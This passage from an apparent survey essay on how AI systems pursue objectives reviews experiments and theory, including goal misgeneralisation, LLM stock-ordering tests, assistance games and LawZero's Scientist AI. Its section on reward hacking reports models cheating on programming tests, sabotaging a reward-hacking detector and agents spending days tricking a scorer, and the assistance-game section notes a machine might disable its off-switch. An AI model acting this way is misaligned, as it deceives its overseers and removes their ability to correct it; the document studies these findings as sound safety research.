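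A model trained to predict text could still reach a goal by continuing text about competent planners, since such text contains good plans. Experiments can determine whether the model's choices serve a stated goal without establishing what happens inside the network.

### A coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin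 to the end.

The goals "get the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the score could not favour one over the other. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small percentage of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to collect it.

The result fits the argument that training can't distinguish between goals that coincide on the training cases. It doesn't show that the agent contained an optimiser, because a habit of moving right whenever the way is clear would produce the same runs.

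### Ordering stock for a stated profit

The newsvendor problem is a convenient test of whether a language model follows a stated objective, because a formula gives the best order. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, told three models to maximise total profit over 15 rounds. Each item sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9, and demand was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment.

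| | Average order at a cost of 3 (best: 225) | Average order at a cost of 9 (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

Tripling the item's cost should have cut the order by 150, from 225 to 75. GPT-4 cut its order by only 7, from 182 to 175, and LLaMA-8B raised its order. When the item is cheap, ordering 182 instead of 225 reduces expected profit by only about 4%. When it is expensive, ordering 75 earns about 114 francs on average, while ordering 175 loses about 84.

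The models also chased demand, moving their orders towards the last round's demand even though each round's demand was independent of the one before. After its largest misses, GPT-4o did this in 83–100% of cases, compared with 17–38% for people.

Liu, Chen and Zhong conclude that these biases persist even when the prompt contains the formula. That holds for LLaMA-8B, but much less for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When the prompt included the formula and demand was between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the optimum. GPT-4's were 13 units too low when the item was cheap and 5 too high when it was expensive. The result evidently depends on the model and the set-up, since all three models are old and *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports the opposite pattern, with model orders clustered near the optimum and human orders widely scattered.

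*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer but fairly small models. It used 1,320 stock-ordering problems, some from real clothing sales, to compare a standard ordering rule, a language model and two ways of combining them. Each problem's costs were summarised by the critical fractile, the same ratio that determines the newspaper seller's best order. At a critical fractile of 0.95, being one item short costs 19 times as much as having one left over, so the shop should nearly always have stock to spare. The results below are for Gemini 3 Flash. The profit score is the share of the profit the shop would make if it met all demand and never had leftovers.

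| Who decides | Profit score | Periods with stock left, fractile 0.50 | Same, fractile 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 0.445 | 47% | 60% |
| Model forecasts, rule orders | 0.501 | 59% | 69% |
| Rule advises, model orders | 0.538 | 67% | 74% |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 74% | 76% |

The model on its own overstocked by about the same amount whatever the costs were. No method could match the fractile exactly, because deliveries took time, but the rule responded to costs more than four times as strongly as the model did. The model still made more profit overall, because it detected shifts in demand and missing orders, which the rule couldn't do. With unreliable deliveries, the model scored 0.353 and the rule 0.154. With steady demand and reliable deliveries, the rule scored higher, at 0.802 to the model's 0.653.

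So the model was better at judging the situation than at applying the objective. For problems with reliable deliveries, predict-then-optimise worked best, with the language model making the forecasts.

### Noticing a problem and overreacting to it

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tried to separate those two abilities. The models they tested manage stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks, during which ports become congested, suppliers fail and demand jumps. The models receive only symptoms of these problems, such as the waiting time for a berth. Each week they place an order and explain it in writing. A unit costs $4 to ship by sea and $15 by air, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

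A skill score of 0 means doing as well as a simple rule that ignores the symptoms, and a score of 1 means matching a program that uses them to update exact probabilities and then picks the cheapest action from a short list.

| Model | Disruptions named | Skill | Scenarios in which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
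| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models identified most disruptions, usually within a week, yet two of them would have done better on average by ignoring the symptoms. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way and weekly demand was about 20. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the scenarios with a price spike, it never fixed its freight rate.

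Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at acting rather than at perceiving. I think the evidence for this is good but incomplete. The detection rate counts the disruptions a model named and doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that named every possible disruption every week would score perfectly. The reference program is also given the true probabilities of each disruption, while the models get only a description in words.

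*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reports another case of overreaction, from a November 2026 test. Language models ran the four companies in a supply chain and were told to minimise the chain's total cost. A warning gave a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the import port for three days. Since the importer normally received 4 units a day, the expected shortage was 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. The model-run chains ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a benchmark chain that added a 6-unit buffer. Most also stocked up at the wholesaler and the retailer, which the port didn't supply directly.

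The warning raised the average cost of all four model-run chains, significantly in two, but lowered the cost of the best benchmark chain. Even when the port did close, the warning didn't measurably help the models.

### Results close to the optimum

Other tests show language models pursuing a stated objective very well. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 attempts at each of three business tasks and hid the key facts from them. In the procurement task, for example, a model gets a budget and a list of deals but has to work out from feedback how useful each product is. The researchers know the hidden facts, so they can compute the best plan and score each model against it.

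On the hardest procurement problems, with 100 products, Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 99.6% of the optimum and found the exact optimum in 8 of 12. Across eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, scores on the hardest problems rose by 41 percentage points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing.

Models can do better still by writing a program that optimises. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol exact mathematical statements of ten classes of problem in stock control, queueing and choosing which products to offer. For each class, the model wrote one algorithm from a single prompt, before seeing the test problems. In every class, the algorithm's average result beat or came within 0.1% of that of the best method reported in earlier papers for each problem. The model did much worse when Baek asked for one algorithm to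 cover all the queueing networks. The good algorithms mostly adapted known ideas, and some of the test problems may have been in the model's training data.

Programming alone does not explain the difference between these results and those of the ordering experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash, and it had all the relevant numbers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on choosing which experiments to run. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting training data, and the stated goal is the highest possible test score. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. For comparison, the researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and kept the best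 attempt at each task.

Jaffe and Sherburn mainly compare how much computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have improved more steadily, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months. The tasks were chosen to have quick feedback and clear scores, so the result may not extend to research that lacks these features.

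Together, these results show that a language model can work towards a goal someone chooses. Gemini's training loss did not include the clothing shop's costs, and Opus's did not include TasteVal's test scores, as far as anyone knows. The models received these goals in a prompt, and how closely they followed them varied widely, from nearly ignoring a cost ratio to beating the best human attempt.

A model's performance on one measure is also a poor guide to its performance on others. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, increasing its starting money roughly 14-fold, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

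### Attention to the score itself

Training on scores can also teach a model to raise its score in ways its developers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. The best controlled evidence is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early and report that every test had passed. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating.

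The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same time, it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

In another version, the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour elsewhere mostly disappeared. Both versions rewarded the same cheating, so even knowing the reward completely would not have been enough to predict how the model behaved outside the tests. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises in ordinary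 training.

Evidence from models in use supports this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The investigation found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation spent days trying to trick its scorer into accepting cheats.

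None of this settles the dispute over whether agents want reward. A model that cheats on a programming test may be repeating a method that earned reward in training, without preferring reward to completing the task. An agent that spends days trying to trick the scorer looks more like Turner's reward optimiser. But evaluation instructions often mention a score, so the agent may be pursuing the goal in its prompt.

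TasteVal also checked for cheating. An automated auditor found none in the final submissions of the current leading models, which suggests that a model can pursue a score for days without gaming it. However, the auditor was itself based on Opus 5.5, and the researchers checked by hand only the submissions it flagged, so any trick that Opus 5.5 fails to recognise would have gone unnoticed.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

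At the clinic, the plan with 8 A and 8 B patients is best both for a manager who cares only about life-years and for one who also gives a little weight to the number of patients. A model that recommends it could have either goal, or could have copied the plan from a similar case. To tell two goals apart, a tester has to find a situation where they lead to different actions, as the CoinRun researchers did by moving the coin. Each test can rule out some goals, but many others will always fit the model's choices.

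To rule out a goal, we also have to assume that the model is able to pursue it. GPT-4's order of 175 at a cost of 9 more likely came from staying too close to the average demand of about 150 than from a different goal, although the order would be right for a seller who minds a missed sale 1.4 times as much as an unsold item. When Fish and colleagues test how a model trades off two goals, such as efficiency and equality in assigning work, they check its ability by also giving it the same or a very similar task with only one goal. If it fails the one-goal task, its choices in the two-goal task are weak evidence of what it favours.

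Sometimes there is no single right choice to compare a model's behaviour with. If two sellers compete repeatedly, both high and low prices can be consistent with maximising long-run profit. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), agents that set one price each period after seeing the full price history kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries, and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with two prompts, both with instructions to maximise long-run profit. A difference in their closing sentences was apparently enough to change the prices substantially. An observer who saw only the prices might conclude that the agents had different goals.

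Some tendencies stay much the same when the prompt is reworded. Fish and colleagues measured how willing models were to wait for a larger payment, and 36 different wordings of the prompt made little difference. A stable tendency like this is a better basis for predicting what a model will do next than one that changes with the wording, whether or not the network contains anything like a goal.

A model's written reasoning provides more evidence, but it can be incomplete. Deb and Krishnan treat the explanations in their experiment as a minimum because a model may respond to a problem without mentioning it. METR found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring this reasoning will probably work for now. But explaining where a motive came from also requires information about training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges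 independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants companies to investigate both the motives behind serious incidents and the origins of those motives, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the investigations.

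## Where the objective comes from

The clinic's manager can tell that a model has returned the wrong plan only if she knows what she wanted. So far she has named a goal, such as life-years, and an optimiser has chosen the plan. Powell thinks people should keep setting the goals, because in his view machines never will. Other researchers doubt that people can write down what they want. They propose that a machine should infer the objective, stay uncertain about it, or do without one.

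### Writing it down

People can read a written objective, argue with it and correct it. Dantzig could trace 500 gallons of vinegar to a single number because he had a formula to check. Obermeyer and colleagues could show what was wrong with the health software because its label, cost, was explicit, and they could then try a different label.

Someone writing an objective first has to remember everything she cares about. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people do this. They asked business students to list every objective that had mattered in choosing their business school. The students then saw a list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of these matched something they had written. Another group did the same for a summer internship they were still looking for, after a week to think about it.

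| Group | Relevant objectives they had listed | Relevant objectives they had left out |
|---|---|---|
| 62 students, business school | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 70 executive students, business school | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 28 students, internship | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the missing objectives were important. In the first group, 10% of students had left out the objective they ranked highest. In the second group, which did the ranking a week later, 35% had. The internship group gave the objectives they had missed an average rating of 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

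A ready-made list may encourage people to tick things they care little about, and the experiments don't show that anyone made a worse choice. But Keeney found a similar gap at Seagate Software, where he interviewed 12 executives about the company's aims, prompted them with categories and let them revise their answers. Their combined list had 39 objectives, of which the average executive had named 14. The executives agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, so asking several people seems to help. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people also produced longer lists, without a loss of quality, when they were given category names or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better.

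Even someone who knows the objective exactly can fail to turn it into numbers. In 2023 Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a small game and told them its goal. A character moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many of 200 steps as possible fed. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The participants had to choose a reward for each of four states and train an agent on it. One of them chose the rewards in the last column:

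| State | Rewards that match the goal | One participant's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

This participant had ranked the states from best to worst, but an agent adds up its rewards over time. With these numbers, it does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, because it collects 0.3 at every step and never risks getting thirsty on the way to the food.

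Most participants (83%) judged the states one by one like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Of the 30 participants, 25 chose rewards that worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 chose rewards that worked in every layout. Of the 22 who had tried several sets of rewards, 15 had discarded one that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard learning method.

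The study tested mostly students on one simple game in an hour-long session, so the failure rate may not apply to professional projects. Professionals probably also design rewards by trial and error, since 92% of the 24 practitioners in a separate survey had done so for their latest reward.

### Inferring it from what the designer wrote

If written rewards are often wrong outside the situations their designers had in mind, a machine could treat them as evidence about the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects only grass and dirt, so she rewards short routes that keep off the grass. The robot then meets lava. Alice did not deliberately choose a value for lava, so a robot that maximises her reward literally may drive straight into it.

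Their main assumption is that a designer tends to choose a proxy reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she designed it for. Suppose a reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares. Let φ be the average features of the routes the robot takes when it optimises Alice's proxy in her training environment. If her true weights are w, the probability that she writes this proxy is

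P(proxy given w) = exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

where w·φ is the true reward of the resulting behaviour, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy she might have written. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's beliefs about her true weights:

P(w given proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Suppose Alice could have written only two proxies, one sending the robot round a lawn and the other sending it across. Going round is worth 2 more to her if she cares about the lawn, and going across is worth 2 more if she doesn't. With β = 1, she writes the first proxy 88% of the time if she cares and 12% of the time if she doesn't. A robot that starts with even odds that she cares and receives the first proxy should therefore be 88% sure that she does.

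The robot's beliefs about lava, however, do not change. No route in the training environment crossed lava, so its weight is always multiplied by zero, and her proxy is equally likely whether the true weight is −10 or +10.

The robot also needs a cautious way to use these beliefs. If it maximised the average reward, it would behave as if it were certain of the average weights, which could be zero for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it sample possible weights and choose the route that scores best under the worst of them. In simulations, their robot entered lava much less often than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled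 lava as target. The cautious robot had to infer Alice's weights from squares that were already classified, which made it harder to tell what it didn't know.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold that Alice never mentioned. The method also needs its set of possible rewards to include one close to the true reward.

Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for this approach, because many of their participants' rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. But the formula treats designers' mistakes as random, and the participants shared a habit of ranking states one by one. A robot that treated the resulting errors as random would draw the wrong conclusions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes having the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then inferring a single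 true reward from all of them. That should help designers who struggle to cover every layout at once, but not those who misunderstand how rewards add up.

### Keeping it uncertain

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of *Inverse Reward Design*, objects to giving a machine any fixed objective. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off can only lower its expected score. People can prevent much of the harm from an incomplete proxy by revising it as the world changes, but only if the machine lets them. A machine that is uncertain what people want can treat an attempt to stop it as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted.

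The formal version is an assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward,

R(state, human's action, assistant's action; θ)

In an assistance game, a parameter θ describes the goal, and only the human knows it. The assistant chooses its actions to maximise the expected total reward, given what the human has done so far. Because the reward depends on θ itself, the assistant gains nothing by misleading the human. An assistant trained on human ratings, by contrast, can gain by fooling the rater, since its reward comes from the ratings.

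Suppose an assistant at the clinic could cancel Friday's follow-up visits to free some nurse-hours. It assigns a 90% probability to the visits being routine, in which case cancelling them gains the manager 10. Otherwise, some patients badly need their visit, and cancelling loses her 60. The manager knows which is true, but asking her reduces her payoff by 1.

| Assistant's choice | Visits are routine (90%) | Visits are needed (10%) | Average |
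|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel without asking | 10 | −60 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 9 | −1 | 8 |

Asking avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 60 = 6 at a cost of 1, so it gains 5. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) derives a general rule for cases like this. The assistant should ask when

chance of harm × (loss avoided − cost of stepping in) > cost of asking

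With stepping in free, as it is here, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 60.

This argument depends on the assistant's probabilities. If it wrongly puts the chance of harm at 1%, asking appears to save only 0.6, so it cancels the visits without asking. The argument also depends on the manager's accuracy. If her answer is correct with probability q, asking first gives an average of 15q − 7, which is worse than not asking when q is below two thirds. When q is below 60%, the assistant would do better on average by cancelling the visits even after she says no. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes research by Russell and others on this conflict, which found that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine that acts on what it infers they want can outperform one that obeys them. People benefit if those inferences are right, but this also means that uncertainty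 alone doesn't guarantee obedience. If the machine has another way to learn the same facts, it may even disable its off-switch, learn them, and then decide.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that a mandate is more than an inferred preference. An assistant might be certain that the manager wants the visits cancelled and still have no authority to cancel them.

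In practice, planning under uncertainty about a complicated goal also takes an enormous amount of computation, and the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the same action can mean different things depending on what the person would have done if they had a different goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether these difficulties make the approach unworkable. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. The task has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. A standard reinforcement-learning method was almost useless because most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, instead trains a network to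 predict the player's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search for good moves.

| Builder | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| With standard method | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player broke one extra block, it removed the others. These results are strong evidence that assistance games can work well beyond toy problems. But the researchers still chose the form of the objective, which counts correct blocks, and trained the assistant on a collection of houses. The assistant therefore assumed that the player wanted a house and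 was uncertain about which one.

In conversation, asking is often the easiest way to learn a goal. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the best question is the one whose answer would most help settle the decision, which may not be about what the assistant is least sure of. The clinic's assistant may not know which nurse the manager likes best, but it needn't ask if the answer wouldn't change the plan. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this reasoning into an assistance game in which either the user or the assistant can end the conversation. Asking in advance is less useful if the user can still correct the assistant after it acts.

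Current language models don't reliably ask for clarification more often as they improve. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models had to place pieces by following a person's instructions, some of them ambiguous. With text input, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 1.6% of turns, GPT-5 in 23.8% and the newer GPT-5.5 in 8.8%. These rates alone don't show which model came closest to asking the right number of questions, because that depends on how bad a misplaced piece is compared with a question.

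### Leaving it out of the model

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a system that has no goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes this system and calls it "Scientist AI". In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to affect the world. The design aims for a lot of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

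At its centre is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. Two features of the training are meant to keep goals out:

- The training data separates facts from claims. If someone wrote that a treatment works, the data records that this person wrote it, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. It therefore learns to explain what people write, including their expressions of ambition or fear, without learning to imitate it.
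- Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, a property LawZero calls consequence-invariance. A footballer who forecasts his own team's defeat can make the forecast come true by playing badly. The predictor's training score depends only on a fixed set of data, so influencing events can't improve it.

The predictor does have a training loss, which measures how far its probabilities are from the ones that the evidence supports. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, examine whether minimising this loss could still produce a dangerous predictor. They prove that, at any point in training,

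probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Random starting parameters would each give a predictor, and these predictors can be sorted by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

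Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random ones, but training finds them anyway, so rarity alone would not be very reassuring. R therefore compares only predictors with the same loss. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, so their case depends on these two arguments. The paper doesn't measure R or C.

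One objection is that training might still produce a hidden optimiser inside the network, like the learned optimisers Hubinger and colleagues warned about. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would have to either show up in the predictor's written explanations or keep up a pattern of errors that the training loss penalises. They concede that some of the network's beliefs might not be expressible in words, so the explanations could miss them. Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

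Much of the system has not been built yet. The July 2026 paper sets out requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no complete algorithm. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and testing the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other AI systems and block actions that are too likely to cause harm.

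Even then, the system's designers have to decide what counts as harm. LawZero explains that they mark certain outcomes as harmful and choose a threshold, and the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of those outcomes by more than the threshold. LawZero stresses that the predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle but does not aim to uphold the principle. Similarly, the doctor with the pneumonia forecast had to judge for herself how bad each outcome would be. A threshold on harm also ignores most benefits, so the system treats an answer that slightly raises the risk of an accident the same way whether it would cure a disease or answer a trivial question.

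An engineer could also turn the predictor into an agent by asking how likely each of thousands of possible actions is to achieve some goal, then taking the most promising one. The engineer would again face all the difficulties of choosing that goal. The search would also tend to pick actions whose chance of success the predictor had overestimated (the optimiser's curse). LawZero puts such searches in separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor checking each action for harm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding independent verification and operational controls around it.

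### What someone still has to decide

All four approaches leave some choices to people. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) argues that anyone who sets up an optimisation decides which interests and considerations to include and how to represent them, often guided by norms and priorities.

Suppose the clinic's A patients all come from outlying villages and its B patients from the town. The plan that gains the most life-years treats 8 villagers and 8 townspeople. The villagers think this is unfair, and the manager agrees to do something about it.

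She could add a bonus to the objective for each villager treated. A bonus below 0.3 life-years changes nothing, because an hour spent on treatment B still adds more. Any bonus above 0.3 shifts the best plan all the way to treating 28 villagers and 3 townspeople. Or she could require the plan to treat at least 16 villagers. The best plan then treats 16 villagers and 6 townspeople and gains 15.2 life-years, 2.4 fewer than before.

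A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the bonus, but it can't justify breaking the limit. Whether the clinic should use a bonus or a limit depends on what it owes the villagers. Some requirements, such as a patient's consent, hardly make sense as things to trade for other gains.

Inferring the objective from the manager's choices wouldn't settle this either. If we assume that she gives every villager some fixed bonus, only a bonus of exactly 0.3 fits her choices of 16 and 6. Treating 8 villagers and treating 28 would then have equal scores, which would imply that she doesn't mind which the clinic does. An assistance game with the same assumption would have the same problem, although the assistant could ask her.

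She is also only one of the people affected. Inverse reward design recovers what the designer wanted, and the assistance game described above has a single human whose reward the assistant shares. If the manager, the nurses and the villagers want different things, someone has to decide whose wishes θ represents and how to combine them. Scientist AI leaves a similar decision to whoever lists the harms.

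*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* recommends documenting such choices so that others can hold the people who made them accountable. It doesn't settle which choices are legitimate. At the clinic, a written record would at least let the villagers see that someone chose the number 16 and ask why it wasn't 20.
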